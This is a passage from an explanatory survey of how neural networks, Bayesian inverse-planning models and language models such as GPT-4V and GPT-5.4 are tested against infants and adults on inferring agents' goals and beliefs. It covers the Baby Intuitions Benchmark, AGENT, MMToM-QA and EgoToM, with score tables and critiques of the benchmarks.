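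In the simulation, pedestrians choose among 24 places and sometimes wrongly believe that a place is closed. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten of the pedestrian's earlier outings. It then compares those outings with the five most recent ones to estimate which places the pedestrian believes are closed, since a pedestrian who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it has shut. The network predicts the current destination using only these two estimates and the path so far, so a researcher can change one estimate, leave the other alone and see how this affects the prediction.

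Halfway along a path, the network picked the right destination 36% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Bayesian inverse planning, using a model of the walkers' movement that closely matched the simulation, got 35%. By the end of the path, inverse planning reached 93% and the network only 56%. Part of this gap is probably because the network averages over the whole path, which dilutes the last and most informative steps.

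The edits mostly had the expected effects. When Doering and colleagues replaced a walker's estimated preferences with a desire for one kind of activity, such as getting food, the predicted destinations shifted towards places that offer it. The average shift was 34 percentage points with preferences the researchers wrote by hand and 15 with preferences averaged from the network's own estimates. When they marked the true destination as closed in the walker's beliefs, the network reliably gave it a lower probability. Similar places became more probable on average, but not consistently across outings.

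The network again inferred beliefs less well than goals. It classified 76% of the walkers' beliefs about individual places correctly, but most of those were true beliefs that a place was open. It scored 33% out of a possible 100% on a stricter measure that counts only how well it identified the places that walkers thought were closed. Removing the belief estimate changed the accuracy of its predictions by less than one percentage point, while removing the preferences made them much worse. A network can therefore predict goals fairly well in this simulation with little ability to identify false beliefs.

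The separation also depends on training the network with every walker's true beliefs and preferences, which real data would not provide. Doering and colleagues do not claim that it could have discovered them from the paths alone. Unlike these walkers, a real person who stops going to a favourite café may just have grown tired of it.

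## The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, given to infants and to neural networks

Doering and colleagues gave their network every walker's true preferences during training, whereas infants must infer preferences from behaviour alone. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) presents neural networks with the same problem infants face. It adapts some of the best-known infant experiments into short cartoons that researchers can show to both infants and networks.

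The cartoons show a grid from above, with simple shapes as agents, objects and tools. Each episode starts with eight familiarization trials, in which an agent behaves consistently. The test trial that follows has two versions, one with an expected outcome and one with an unexpected outcome. The observer is right if the unexpected outcome surprises it more. A program generates the cartoons, so each task has 1,000 of these pairs.

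### Five questions about an agent

One task, modeled on Woodward's experiment with the two toys, tests whether the observer infers that the agent prefers a particular object. In the familiarization trials, the agent always starts from the same place and goes to, say, a blue object near the top of the grid rather than a red one near the bottom. The objects then switch places. In the expected outcome the agent goes to the blue object, and in the unexpected outcome it goes to the red one.

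The unexpected outcome looks more familiar, because the agent takes its old path to its old destination. A network that rated the test trials by their resemblance to the earlier ones would rate the expected outcome as more surprising and score well below chance. Gandhi and colleagues used the same kind of arrangement in most of the tasks.

Another task tests whether the observer ties a preference to one agent, as Buresh and Woodward's infants seemed to. After eight trials with one agent, either that agent or a newcomer goes to the object that the first agent had passed over. This should surprise the observer only if the familiar agent does it. The task can't reveal whether these networks project their own goals onto the agents, because the networks only predict what happens in the cartoon and have no preference of their own between the objects.

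In the blocked-goals task, the agent goes to the object it likes less. In one version, barriers enclose its preferred object. In the other, the agent can reach both objects, so its choice is unexpected. Gandhi and colleagues based the task partly on a study in which 16-month-olds expected an agent to reach for an object in an open container rather than an identical one under a lid.

In the task on instrumental steps, a green barrier encloses the object. The agent fetches a key, puts it in a lock to remove the barrier, and then goes to the object. In one version of the test the barrier is missing, and in another it is present but blocks nothing, so the agent has no reason to fetch the key in either. In a third version the agent fetches the key in both outcomes, but the barrier blocks the object in only one.

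The last task is about efficient paths and is based on the experiment in which a circle jumped over nothing. The agent goes around a barrier eight times, and then the barrier disappears or moves. In the unexpected outcome, the agent takes either the old path, which is now needlessly long, or a different inefficient path that takes as long as the efficient one. Another version compares two agents that both take a needless detour at test. Only one had been efficient before, so only its detour should be surprising.

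The agents are assumed to know the whole grid, so their beliefs don't affect the answers. Gandhi and colleagues say their benchmark tests reasoning about intentions, which they describe as only one possible component of theory of mind, and leaves out reasoning about what other agents perceive and believe. They suggest a separate benchmark for perception and belief.

### How the networks of 2021 did

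Gandhi and colleagues first trained their networks on about 22,400 episodes of four simpler tasks, all with expected outcomes. In one task, the agent crossed the grid to a single object. In another, two objects were next to the agent, and it kept choosing the same one. To pass the preferred-object test, a network had to combine what it could learn from these two tasks, because the agent in the test both chooses between objects and travels to the one it chooses.

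All the networks were modelled on ToMnet, an earlier network that condenses an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers and uses that list to predict what the agent will do next. Two of them predicted the agent's next move. One, which we call the snapshot network, averaged over moments sampled from the familiarization trials and ignored their order. The other, the sequence network, read each trial in order. The video network also read the trials in order, but it predicted the whole next frame of the video.

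To measure a network's surprise at a test trial, the researchers took its largest prediction error at any single step. They also tried the average error, but it consistently gave lower scores. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the unexpected outcome produced the larger error.

| Task | Snapshot network | Sequence network | Video network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred object | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
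| Preference tied to one agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Blocked goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Instrumental steps, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental steps, barrier that blocks nothing | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Instrumental steps, barrier that blocks in one outcome only | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |
| Efficient path, compared with the old path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficient path, compared with an equally long-lasting one | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
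| Detours by efficient and inefficient agents | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |

None of the networks learned which object the agent preferred. The snapshot network got about three in four pairs wrong, as we would expect if it had learned the location the agent went to rather than the object it chose. The sequence and video networks scored at chance because they tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which one it had chosen before. They had predicted the agent's choices successfully in training, when both objects were beside the agent. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the longer journeys in the test were too different from those in training.

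The high scores are also easy to misread. The networks predicted that agents take the shortest path to an object, which is enough for nearly full marks on efficiency and on the instrumental task without a barrier. That prediction doesn't help when the agent needs the key, and the scores there were only 47% to 63%. The averages for the instrumental task ran from 67% to 80%, so someone who saw only those might conclude that the networks partly understood what the key was for. Even the networks' success at predicting short paths depended on how the scene looked. When the researchers redrew the cartoons in three dimensions, the video network's score against the old path fell from 99.2% to 66.3%.

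### Eleven-month-olds watch the cartoons

The benchmark's correct answers came from separate infant experiments, which used different displays and infants of different ages. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested whether 11-month-olds would give the same answers when shown the benchmark's own cartoons over Zoom. An experimenter who didn't know which trial was playing timed how long each infant looked. The last frame stayed on the screen until the infant looked away for two seconds or until a minute had passed.

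The researchers first tested 26 infants on only the preferred-object and efficient-path tasks. The infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in both. For a second experiment, the researchers registered their plan in advance and tested 58 infants on six tasks, counting the inefficient agent as a separate task. Thirty-two infants completed all six.

The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if infants really looked equally long at both outcomes. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

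| Task | Infants | Looked significantly longer at the unexpected outcome | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred object | 48 | Yes | 0.049 |
| Preference tied to one agent | 49 | No | 0.071 |
| Blocked goal | 47 | No | 0.891 |
| Efficient path | 47 | Yes | 0.008 |
| Path of a previously inefficient agent | 49 | No | 0.119 |
| Instrumental steps | 48 | No | 0.853 |

The preferred-object result is barely significant. If there were no real effects, six independent tests would still have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result. But infants showed the same difference in the first experiment (p = 0.040) and in Woodward's original study, so it is probably real. The result for efficient paths is stronger. The first experiment's published test statistic for that task doesn't match its p-value, but the second experiment's does, and it found an effect in the same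 direction.

The infants' failures may be partly due to the cartoons. In the task with two agents, the newcomer appeared only in the expected outcome, and infants tended to look longer at that outcome, perhaps just because the newcomer was unfamiliar. Buresh and Woodward had avoided this by showing the second actor in both outcomes. In the task with blocked goals, the barriers changed position between the familiarization trials and the test, so infants may have thought the agent was now somewhere else. The infants also had no experience of the key, whereas those who passed earlier tests of this kind had watched familiar actions, such as pulling a cloth to bring a toy closer, or had first tried the tool themselves.

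Stojnić and colleagues also noted that infants apparently took the barriers in the efficient-path task to block the agent's movement but not its sight. A barrier often stood between the agent and its object, but infants still expected the agent to head for the object by the best route. If they had thought the agent couldn't see past a barrier, they would have had to consider whether it knew where the object was.

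To compare infants with networks, the researchers retrained all three networks and put their prediction errors and the infants' looking times on a common scale. They then measured the distance between each network's pattern across the six tasks and the infants' pattern. The distances were 0.297 for the video network, 0.319 for the sequence network and 0.492 for the snapshot network. A hypothetical observer that is never surprised was closer to the infants than any network, at 0.143. This shows that the networks were unlike infants, but it also reflects how little the infants' looking times differed on most tasks.

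Their conclusion about inefficient agents is less convincing. Stojnić and colleagues write that infants expected even a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently in a new setting, and that the networks did not. But the infants showed no significant difference on that task. The claim rests on the lack of a significant difference between their responses to the two kinds of agent, which could mean that the experiment was too small to detect one. Gandhi and colleagues had also described the networks in the opposite way, as wrongly expecting efficiency from agents that had been inefficient. Gandhi and colleagues compared an efficient agent's detour with an inefficient agent's detour, while Stojnić and colleagues compared an inefficient agent's detour with its own efficient path.

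So 11-month-olds clearly matched the benchmark's expected answers on only two of the six tasks. A system with a perfect score would match what the benchmark's designers concluded from a large body of infant research, but not the behavior of the infants who watched these cartoons.

### A model that starts with goals and preferences

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) instead applies inverse planning, with the same formula for β, and adds a layer above it in which each agent has its own lasting preferences and its own β. The model updates its estimates of both from one trial to the next.

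The arithmetic for preferences is simple. With two objects and no evidence, the model gives each a probability of one half. If it can tell which object the agent chose in every trial, the probability that the agent will choose a given object next is

(times the agent has chosen it + 1) ÷ (trials seen + 2)

After eight trials in which the agent always chose the blue object, the model assigns blue a probability of 0.9 and red 0.1. One of its measures of surprise is how far these probabilities move during the test trial. If the agent goes to blue, the probability of blue rises from 0.9 to about 1, a change of about 0.1. If it goes to red, the probability of red rises from 0.1 to about 1, a change of about 0.9. The objects' locations make no difference.

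The same calculation also works for a new agent. The model has seen no trials with this agent, so each object starts at 0.5 and the change is 0.5 whichever one the agent chooses. That is less than the 0.9 for a familiar agent that abandons its favourite, which matches the benchmark's correct answer. For blocked goals, the model removes any object the agent can't reach and divides the probability among the rest. If barriers enclose the blue object, the red one starts at 1, so the agent's choice of red is not surprising.

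Two other measures cover the remaining tasks. One is the change in the estimate of β, which is large when an agent that had always been efficient takes a detour. The other is how improbable the agent's moves are under every goal and β the model allows. The model converts each measure into a plausibility rating between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three, so a trial that is odd in only one respect still gets a low overall rating.

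It scored 99.7% on preferred objects, 99.2% on preferences tied to one agent, 99.7% on blocked goals, 98.5% on instrumental steps and 96.0% on efficiency. The networks did slightly better on a few parts, such as comparing the efficient path with one of equal duration, but much worse overall.

One objection is that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built the model to suit the tasks. It assumes that goals are objects and that each agent has its own preferences. It has a special rule for objects out of reach, and its list of possible actions includes picking up a key and using it on a lock. It also reads the position and identity of every shape from data files that come with the videos, while the networks had to work from images. The researchers set the plausibility ratings using 220 artificial episodes that resembled the test and included implausible behaviour, whereas the networks saw no implausible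 episodes in training.

A single model handled all five tasks, and most of its assumptions are about agents in general and would apply outside the grid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a version that inferred the positions from three-dimensional scenes did similarly well. They accept that such models take more work to design, and that the design gets harder as the surroundings and goals become more realistic. The scores are good evidence that a few assumptions about preferences and efficiency are enough to answer the benchmark's questions, but no evidence that a system could discover those assumptions by watching videos, which was the harder problem Gandhi and colleagues had set.

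### AGENT, a benchmark with hills and hidden walls

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a similar benchmark developed at the same time, with 8,400 three-dimensional animations of agents that jump walls, climb ramps and cross bridges. Both benchmarks test preferred objects and efficient paths. Instead of tests with newcomers and keys, *AGENT* has tests in which the observer must infer a hidden obstacle from a detour, or a preference from the effort an agent makes, as the ten-month-olds did with barriers and ramps. It also has no tests of false beliefs. Adults rated how surprising 240 of the test videos were, and their average ratings were higher for the unexpected outcome than for the expected one in every pair. Individual adults ordered 91% of pairs correctly.

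Shu and colleagues compared a Bayesian planner with a built-in physics simulator to an extended version of ToMnet. In the main tests, both models received the exact positions of everything in the scene, so the comparison is fairer than the one on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark.

| What the training left out | Bayesian planner | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 96% | 90% |
| One type of trial within each scenario | 94% | 65% |
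| One whole scenario | 94% | 71% |

The network's 90%, which looks close to human performance, came partly from a shortcut. On preferred objects, the network scored 100% when the less preferred object stood behind the harder obstacle, but only 57% when both objects were equally easy to reach at test, the simplest type of trial. It had learned that agents avoid hard obstacles, which gives the right answer in the first case without any information about what the agent prefers. In one type of trial on efficient paths, the surprising video shows an agent passing straight through a wall. Training never includes these surprising videos, but it normally includes the expected versions of the same trials. When Shu and colleagues left out the expected versions too, the network ranked only 5% of the pairs correctly.

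### Newer systems

The low scores on preferences came from small networks trained from scratch on one set of cartoons, and later designs have done better. In *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023) combined a network that represents the relations between things in a scene with a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, which processes the earlier trials. They report the best results yet on three of the five tasks in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, with improvements of up to 48.9%. Those improvements must be over earlier networks, since the Bayesian model had left almost no room for improvement. They also report that their network, unlike existing methods, ties preferences to particular agents, so a learned system can make at least some progress on the distinction that the 2021 networks missed altogether.

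A brief search found no published Baby Intuitions Benchmark score for a current multimodal language model, which takes in images or video as well as text, so it is harder to say how one would do. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and Bethge (2025) found that vision-based language models fell short of people on other visual tests of intuitive psychology, but they tested models older than those of 2026. Researchers could show a current model the eight trials and ask it to rate how surprising each ending is, as Shu and colleagues did with adults. They would need to report results for each part of a task separately, because an average could again hide the use of a rule such as "agents go to the nearest object".

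## MMToM-QA: questions about goals and beliefs in household videos

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark leaves out beliefs. But people at home often look for things without knowing where they are, and an observer who wants to know what someone is looking for has to consider where they have already looked. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), short for "multimodal theory of mind question answering", tests models on such searches, with separate questions about goals and beliefs.

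The benchmark has 134 videos of a computer-generated person searching an apartment for everyday objects, such as a plate or a bottle of wine. The videos average 36 actions each. A program generated 600 questions about clips from these videos, 300 about beliefs and 300 about goals, each with two possible answers. Each clip comes with a text that lists what is in the apartment and what the person does.

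In one clip, Emily walks into the kitchen, opens and closes a cabinet, and moves on. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The video shows her walking past a wine glass without picking it up. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave, which she hasn't opened yet. Together, these two facts make the cupcake the better answer.

### Seven kinds of question

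Each belief question includes a hypothetical goal and asks what the person believes. There are three kinds, with 100 questions each. In the first, Elizabeth is about to open a fridge that contains wine. If she has been trying to get wine, she probably thinks there is some in the fridge. In the second, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that contains no cupcake. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, she probably thinks there is one inside, although she is wrong. In the third, Charles has passed the fridge without opening it and is searching elsewhere. If he has been trying to get salmon, he probably doesn't think it is in the fridge.

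There are four kinds of goal question, with 75 questions each.

| Kind of goal question | What happens | Possible goals | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal given a true belief | James opens a fridge that contains apples and closes it. After looking in the microwave, he walks to a cabinet that contains apples and wine. | Wine or an apple | Wine |
| Goal given a false belief | Mark walks towards a cabinet that contains a water glass. The question supposes that he thinks there isn't one inside. | A water glass or a cupcake | A cupcake |
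| Goal given an updated belief | Mary opens a cabinet that contains chips and closes it again. | Chips or a condiment bottle | A condiment bottle |
| Goal given future actions | William opens a cabinet that contains a wine glass and closes it. He walks on in the direction of a dishwasher that contains a dish bowl. | A wine glass or a dish bowl | A dish bowl |

Only Mark's question states a belief. In the others, the observer has to work out what the person believes from what that person has seen. James knows there are apples in the fridge because he has just looked there. Mary may not have known what was in the cabinet before she opened it, but now she knows it contains chips.

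The correct answer is only the more probable one, because James might have been hoping for a nicer apple. To choose the answers, Jin and colleagues' program kept a list of possible combinations of goal and belief. It removed a combination if the planning software that controls the simulated person would have acted differently with that goal and belief. Each question offers one answer that was still on the list and one that was not.

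### Comparing two goals

Jin and colleagues also built a system, BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models), to answer the questions. Inverse planning requires the probability of each action under each possible goal. Computing these probabilities by planning for every goal is much slower in an apartment with about 26 objects and 16 containers and surfaces than in a small maze, so BIP-ALM gets them from a language model.

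The system turns the video and the text into a list of facts, such as "the cupcake is in the fridge", and a list of actions. For each possible goal, it tracks where the person might still expect to find the object, removing places where she has looked without finding it. It then gives a language model the facts, the goal and the remaining places, and uses the model's probability for the action she took. Jin and colleagues trained two small language models, GPT-J and LLaMA 2, for this task on 1,000 other simulated videos, but showed them no example questions.

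To compare two goals, BIP-ALM divides the probability of each action under one goal by its probability under the other, and multiplies the results:

P(goal 1 | actions) ÷ P(goal 2 | actions) = the product, over all the actions, of P(action | goal 1, belief) ÷ P(action | goal 2, belief)

The system treats the two goals as equally likely beforehand, so the priors cancel. If the question supposes a belief, the system also multiplies the ratio by a factor for how well that belief fits what the person has seen. It chooses goal 1 if the final ratio is above 1.

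Mary, for example, opened a cabinet containing chips and closed it again. Goal 1 is the condiment bottle and goal 2 is the chips. Before she opens the cabinet, she doesn't know what is in it, so she is equally likely to open it whichever she wants, and the first ratio is 1. Then she sees the chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she would close the cabinet without taking them 5% of the time if she wanted them and 90% of the time if she wanted the condiment bottle. The second ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. The condiment bottle is therefore 18 times as likely as the chips to be her goal, which makes its probability about 0.95.

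BIP-ALM's figures for a similar question are less decisive. Karen opens an oven that contains a plate and then closes it, and the possible goals are salmon and a plate. The system's ratio of salmon to plate is 0.73 after she opens the oven and 1.32 after she closes it. The second ratio gives the right answer, but it makes the probability of salmon only 0.57, which is low for someone who has just left a plate behind. The first ratio is also questionable. Jin and colleagues explain that the system favours the plate because there is one in the oven, but Karen had not looked inside before she opened it. Unless she had some reason to expect a plate there, opening the oven is no evidence that she wants one.

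The same method can answer a belief question by keeping the goal fixed and comparing two beliefs. In one question, a woman who wants a water glass is about to open a microwave. BIP-ALM estimated that she was 1.82 times as likely to do this if she thought there was a water glass inside as if she did not, and correctly inferred that she falsely believed there was one.

### The scores of 2024

Jin and colleagues tested people and models with video and text together, text alone, and video alone. Chance is 50% on every kind of question. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's leading language model, and GPT-4V was the version that accepted images. SymbolicToM is an earlier tool designed to help language models track what each character in a story believes. The last four columns break down the goal score by the assumption in the question.

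| Who answered | Input | Beliefs | Goals | True belief | False belief | Updated belief | Future actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Video and text | 97.5 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4V | Video and text | 55.3 | 34.7 | 56.0 | 26.7 | 4.0 | 52.0 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | Video and text | 80.3 | 73.3 | 62.7 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| People | Text | 91.0 | 74.0 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
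| GPT-4 | Text | 62.0 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4 with SymbolicToM | Text | 78.3 | 47.7 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 50.7 |

(BIP-ALM's four goal scores average 73.0, although the paper prints 73.3.)

People, GPT-4V and BIP-ALM all did worse on goals than on beliefs, but only GPT-4V did worse than chance on goals. The comparison with BIP-ALM is not entirely fair, because GPT-4V received eight still frames from each video, while BIP-ALM received the exact outline of every object and the exact pose of the person. But poor vision can't be the main reason for GPT-4V's low score on goals, because GPT-4 scored almost the same from text alone.

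GPT-4V scored 4.0% on questions about goals after an updated belief. It got three of the 75 questions right, when guessing would have got about 37. A score that far below chance means the model was using relevant information but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V treated the objects in the container the person had opened as the only possible goals. It would then conclude that Mary wanted the chips because she had opened the cabinet where they were, even though she had left them there. When GPT-4V had only the video, without a text that listed the contents of each container, its score on these questions rose to 48.0%.

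The same tendency could explain GPT-4V's answers about beliefs. It scored 94% when the object was really in the container the person was about to open, but 13% when it wasn't. In both cases, it seems to have based its answer on what was in the container, not on what the person knew.

Improving a model's answers about beliefs doesn't necessarily make it good at inferring goals, as the results with SymbolicToM suggest. With SymbolicToM, GPT-4's score on beliefs rose from 62.0% to 78.3%, mostly because its score on false beliefs rose from 12% to 61%. Its score on goals rose from 34.0% to 47.7%, still slightly below chance, and it got every goal question wrong when the person's belief had been updated. Because each clip has only one person, SymbolicToM just picks out the sentences that mention the objects in the question. That removes distractions, but a model that treats whatever is in the cabinet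 as Mary's goal will still choose the chips.

Part of the gap between goal and belief scores may come from what information the questions give. Every belief question gives the model a goal to assume, but three of the four kinds of goal question leave it to infer the belief. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4V did much worse on Mark's kind of question, which states the belief, than on James's kind, which doesn't. The gap also doesn't appear on every benchmark. On EgoToM, which also uses videos, models do better on goal questions than on belief questions.

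### Better probabilities

Jin and colleagues' results also suggest that the inverse-planning formula isn't enough by itself. Before they trained LLaMA 2 on the household videos, BIP-ALM scored 29.3% on questions about goals after an updated belief. Without that training, the language model apparently gave too high a probability to someone finding what she wants and leaving it there.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, tried much larger language models in the same kind of system, but size alone did not solve the problem. With an untrained Llama 3.1 of 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the system scored 60.0% on goals overall and only 21.3% after an updated belief.

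Training such a large model is expensive, so the system uses a small model, trained on household videos, to correct the large one. For each action, the system divides the small model's probability after training by its probability before training, then multiplies the large model's probability by the result. For example, if training tripled the small model's probability that Mary would take the chips she wanted, the system triples the large model's probability for that action. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

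With this correction, the score on questions about goals after an updated belief rose from 21.3% to 75.5%. The system scored 87.1% on beliefs and 76.9% on goals. Zhang and colleagues report an overall score of 81.3%, averaged across the seven kinds of question. They also tested the system in five new settings, including outer space and a medieval castle, where its goal scores stayed between 75% and 77%.

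They also tested two newer language models, which reason at length before answering, on text alone. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on beliefs and 51.4% on goals, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 64.3% and 46.8%. On goals after an updated belief, the two models scored 45.0% and 38.7%. That is no better than guessing, but they no longer chose the wrong object almost every time.

A model can also do better without extra training if it has to consider the actions one at a time. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4 reason about what the person would probably do next under each possible goal, then applied Bayes' rule to its estimates. They tested this only on the goal questions, with text alone. GPT-4's average on those questions rose from 34.0% to 67.5%. On the ones where the person's belief had been updated,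 its score rose from 2.7% to 80.4%, above the 65.0% that people scored from text. So GPT-4 could judge that someone who wants chips would take them, but it didn't use that judgment when asked directly what Mary wanted. The method helped much less on questions that supposed a false belief, where the score was 46.6%.

Gelpí and colleagues found the same weakness in a version of the story about the student and the food trucks. An agent passes up a Chinese restaurant, goes to look at a Japanese one, finds it closed and returns to the Chinese one. They asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to divide its confidence among 20 descriptions of the agent's tastes. The description that fits best ranks Japanese food first, Chinese second and Mexican third. GPT-4o gave it only 1.2% when asked directly, but 48.4% with step-by-step inverse planning. Two other prompting methods made GPT-4o more confident that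 the agent preferred Chinese food, even though the agent returned to the Chinese restaurant only after finding the Japanese one closed.

### Has the gap closed?

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, report results for more recent models and methods. The table includes their own method, PIP-ToM, and two earlier ones, AutoToM and PDDL-Mind. AutoToM automatically selects which mental states to include in a Bayesian model. PDDL-Mind turns a story into a formal record of events and who saw or heard them.

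| Model or method | Beliefs | Goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o alone | 55.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 |
| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o, text only | 91.0 | 85.7 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7 | 90.3 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 |

The gap between goals and beliefs has widened for general-purpose models used on their own. GPT-4V scored 21 points lower on goals than on beliefs, and GPT-5.4 scored 48 points lower. GPT-5.4 matched people on beliefs but scored near 50% on goals, which is chance level. It may have been guessing, or it may have been right on some kinds of question and consistently wrong on others, like the 14-month-olds who gave everyone crackers. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

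Judged only on the belief half of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 would seem to understand these videos as well as people do. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used only that half, but to study how models represent beliefs internally.

With the right method, a language model can now match people on both the belief questions and the goal questions. PIP-ToM's main idea is to separate what happened from what the person could know. It records what each person saw, heard and did, and classifies each possible answer as a claim about a belief, a goal or something else. It then updates the probabilities in a Bayesian model using the evidence in that person's record that bears on the claim.

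Both parts matter much more for goals than for beliefs. When Liao and colleagues let the GPT-4o version use everything that had happened instead of the person's own record, its score on goals fell from 90.3% to 76.0%, while its score on beliefs fell only from 99.7% to 97.7%. When they removed the part that matches evidence to claims, the goal score fell to 70.5% and the belief score to 96.7%.

In another experiment, they replaced the Bayesian inference, where possible, with simple matching between each answer and the person's record. Matching was possible for 290 of the 300 belief questions and got all of them right. It was possible for only 185 goal questions and got 66% of those right. An observer can apparently answer nearly all the belief questions by looking up what the person has seen, but has to infer many of the goals.

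PIP-ToM's results call for some caution because it relies on fixed rules that its designers wrote for particular kinds of task. It is also risky to conclude that it infers goals better than people do. People's score of 88.5% comes from a sample of 120 of the benchmark's questions, each answered by five people, and the majority chose the correct answer to every one.

### How much the benchmark tests

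Simulated people are a reasonable starting point because the researchers know exactly what each one wants and believes. But the same kind of planning software controls the people in the training and test videos, which gives an advantage to any system trained on the training videos. To test how much this matters, Jin and colleagues had three volunteers control the simulated person in two new apartments and pursue assigned goals. They made 120 questions from the 40 videos. On goals, BIP-ALM scored 68.3% with LLaMA 2 and 75.0% with GPT-J, while GPT-4V scored 45.0%. GPT-4V again did badly when the person had updated a belief, answering two of 15 questions correctly. Its mistakes therefore don't seem to depend on the planning software, although the sample is small.

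A more serious problem is that simple rules can answer many of the questions. Each belief question mentions a container, and the right answer is always that the person thinks the object is there if they are about to open it, and that they don't if they have passed it by. A model could therefore get full marks on beliefs by checking which container the person is heading for, without any concept of belief. There is no evidence that GPT-5.4 does this, but its 98% score doesn't rule it out.

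The goal questions have a similar weakness. In the examples about James, Mary and William, the wrong answer is an object the person has already found and left behind. In Mark's example, it is the object he doesn't expect to find where he is going. A model can rule out the wrong answer in all four cases without considering why the person might want the other object. It still has to track what the person has seen, which GPT-4 apparently failed to do for Mary.

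GPT-4's answers also depended heavily on the prompt. On Mark's kind of question, it scored 42.7% with no examples, 100% after seeing two example questions with answers, and 5.3% when told to reason step by step. An ability to infer goals shouldn't vary this much with the prompt, so the perfect score probably reflects a pattern that GPT-4 picked up from the examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the best models match people on many tests of theory of mind, but that simple changes to a test's format can make them fail.

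Because each question offers only two options, a model also doesn't have to decide which goals to consider. In a real kitchen, Mary might just be checking whether the cabinet is clean. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that all their videos show people searching for objects at home, and they hope to add desires, emotions and constraints later. Unlike the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, MMToM-QA doesn't test whether a model can infer a lasting preference from several choices.

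Models may also have seen the questions during training, because Jin and colleagues put their data online in 2024. This might have raised GPT-5.4's score on beliefs, but a model that had memorised the answers would probably have scored higher than 49.7% on goals. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, avoided the problem by generating new stories with a program. They tested false beliefs, preferences and goal-directed reasoning, and models had the most trouble with goal-directed reasoning. This makes it less likely that the low scores on goals are specific to the household videos.

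### What one person thinks another wants

Each MMToM-QA question involves only one person. A later benchmark, MuMA-ToM (Shi and others, 2025), shows people interacting and includes questions about what one person believes another's goal to be. In an example that Liao and colleagues describe, Jessica knows that a magazine is on the table but tells Kevin that it is in the bedroom cabinet, where he looks and finds nothing. To work out whether she meant to help or hinder him, an observer must consider where she thought the magazine was and what she thought he wanted. People score 98.9% on questions about beliefs, 94.4% on questions about social goals such as helping, and 87.1% on questions about what one person thinks another's goal is. On its own, GPT-4o scored 85.3%, 57.0% and 48.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.7%, 84.7% and 82.0%. GPT-5.4 comes within about five points of people on beliefs about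 goals, although it scores at chance at working out what one person is looking for in an apartment. This difference may arise because the people in MuMA-ToM talk to each other, and what they say can reveal what they want.

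## EgoToM: a benchmark on which goals are easier than beliefs

Liao and colleagues found that on MMToM-QA's household videos, GPT-5.4 does as well as people on questions about beliefs but no better than guessing on questions about goals. On EgoToM, models do about as well as people on goals but much worse on beliefs. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) built EgoToM at Meta from Ego4D, a large collection of videos that people recorded with wearable cameras during everyday activities. The benchmark has 351 questions about the camera wearer's goal, 334 about the wearer's beliefs and 354 about what the wearer will do next.

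Each question is about a moment in a five-minute clip, and the viewer sees only the footage before that moment. Chance level is 33% for the goal questions, which have three options, and 25% for the belief and action questions, which have four.

### How GPT-4-Turbo wrote the answers

MMToM-QA's designers knew what each simulated person wanted because they had programmed it. Ego4D has no record of what its camera wearers wanted, but human annotators had written timestamped descriptions of their actions. Li and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to infer the wearers' goals and beliefs from these descriptions.

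GPT-4-Turbo wrote the correct answers for EgoToM. It was given the narrations for a whole clip and told to choose a moment in the second half when the wearer moved on to something new. It then wrote down the wearer's goal from that moment on, three actions that followed, and the belief that led to them. In an example from the instructions, a woman whose goal is to sew a piece of cloth picks up scissors. She trims a thread and passes it through a needle because she believes the thread is too thick for the needle's eye.

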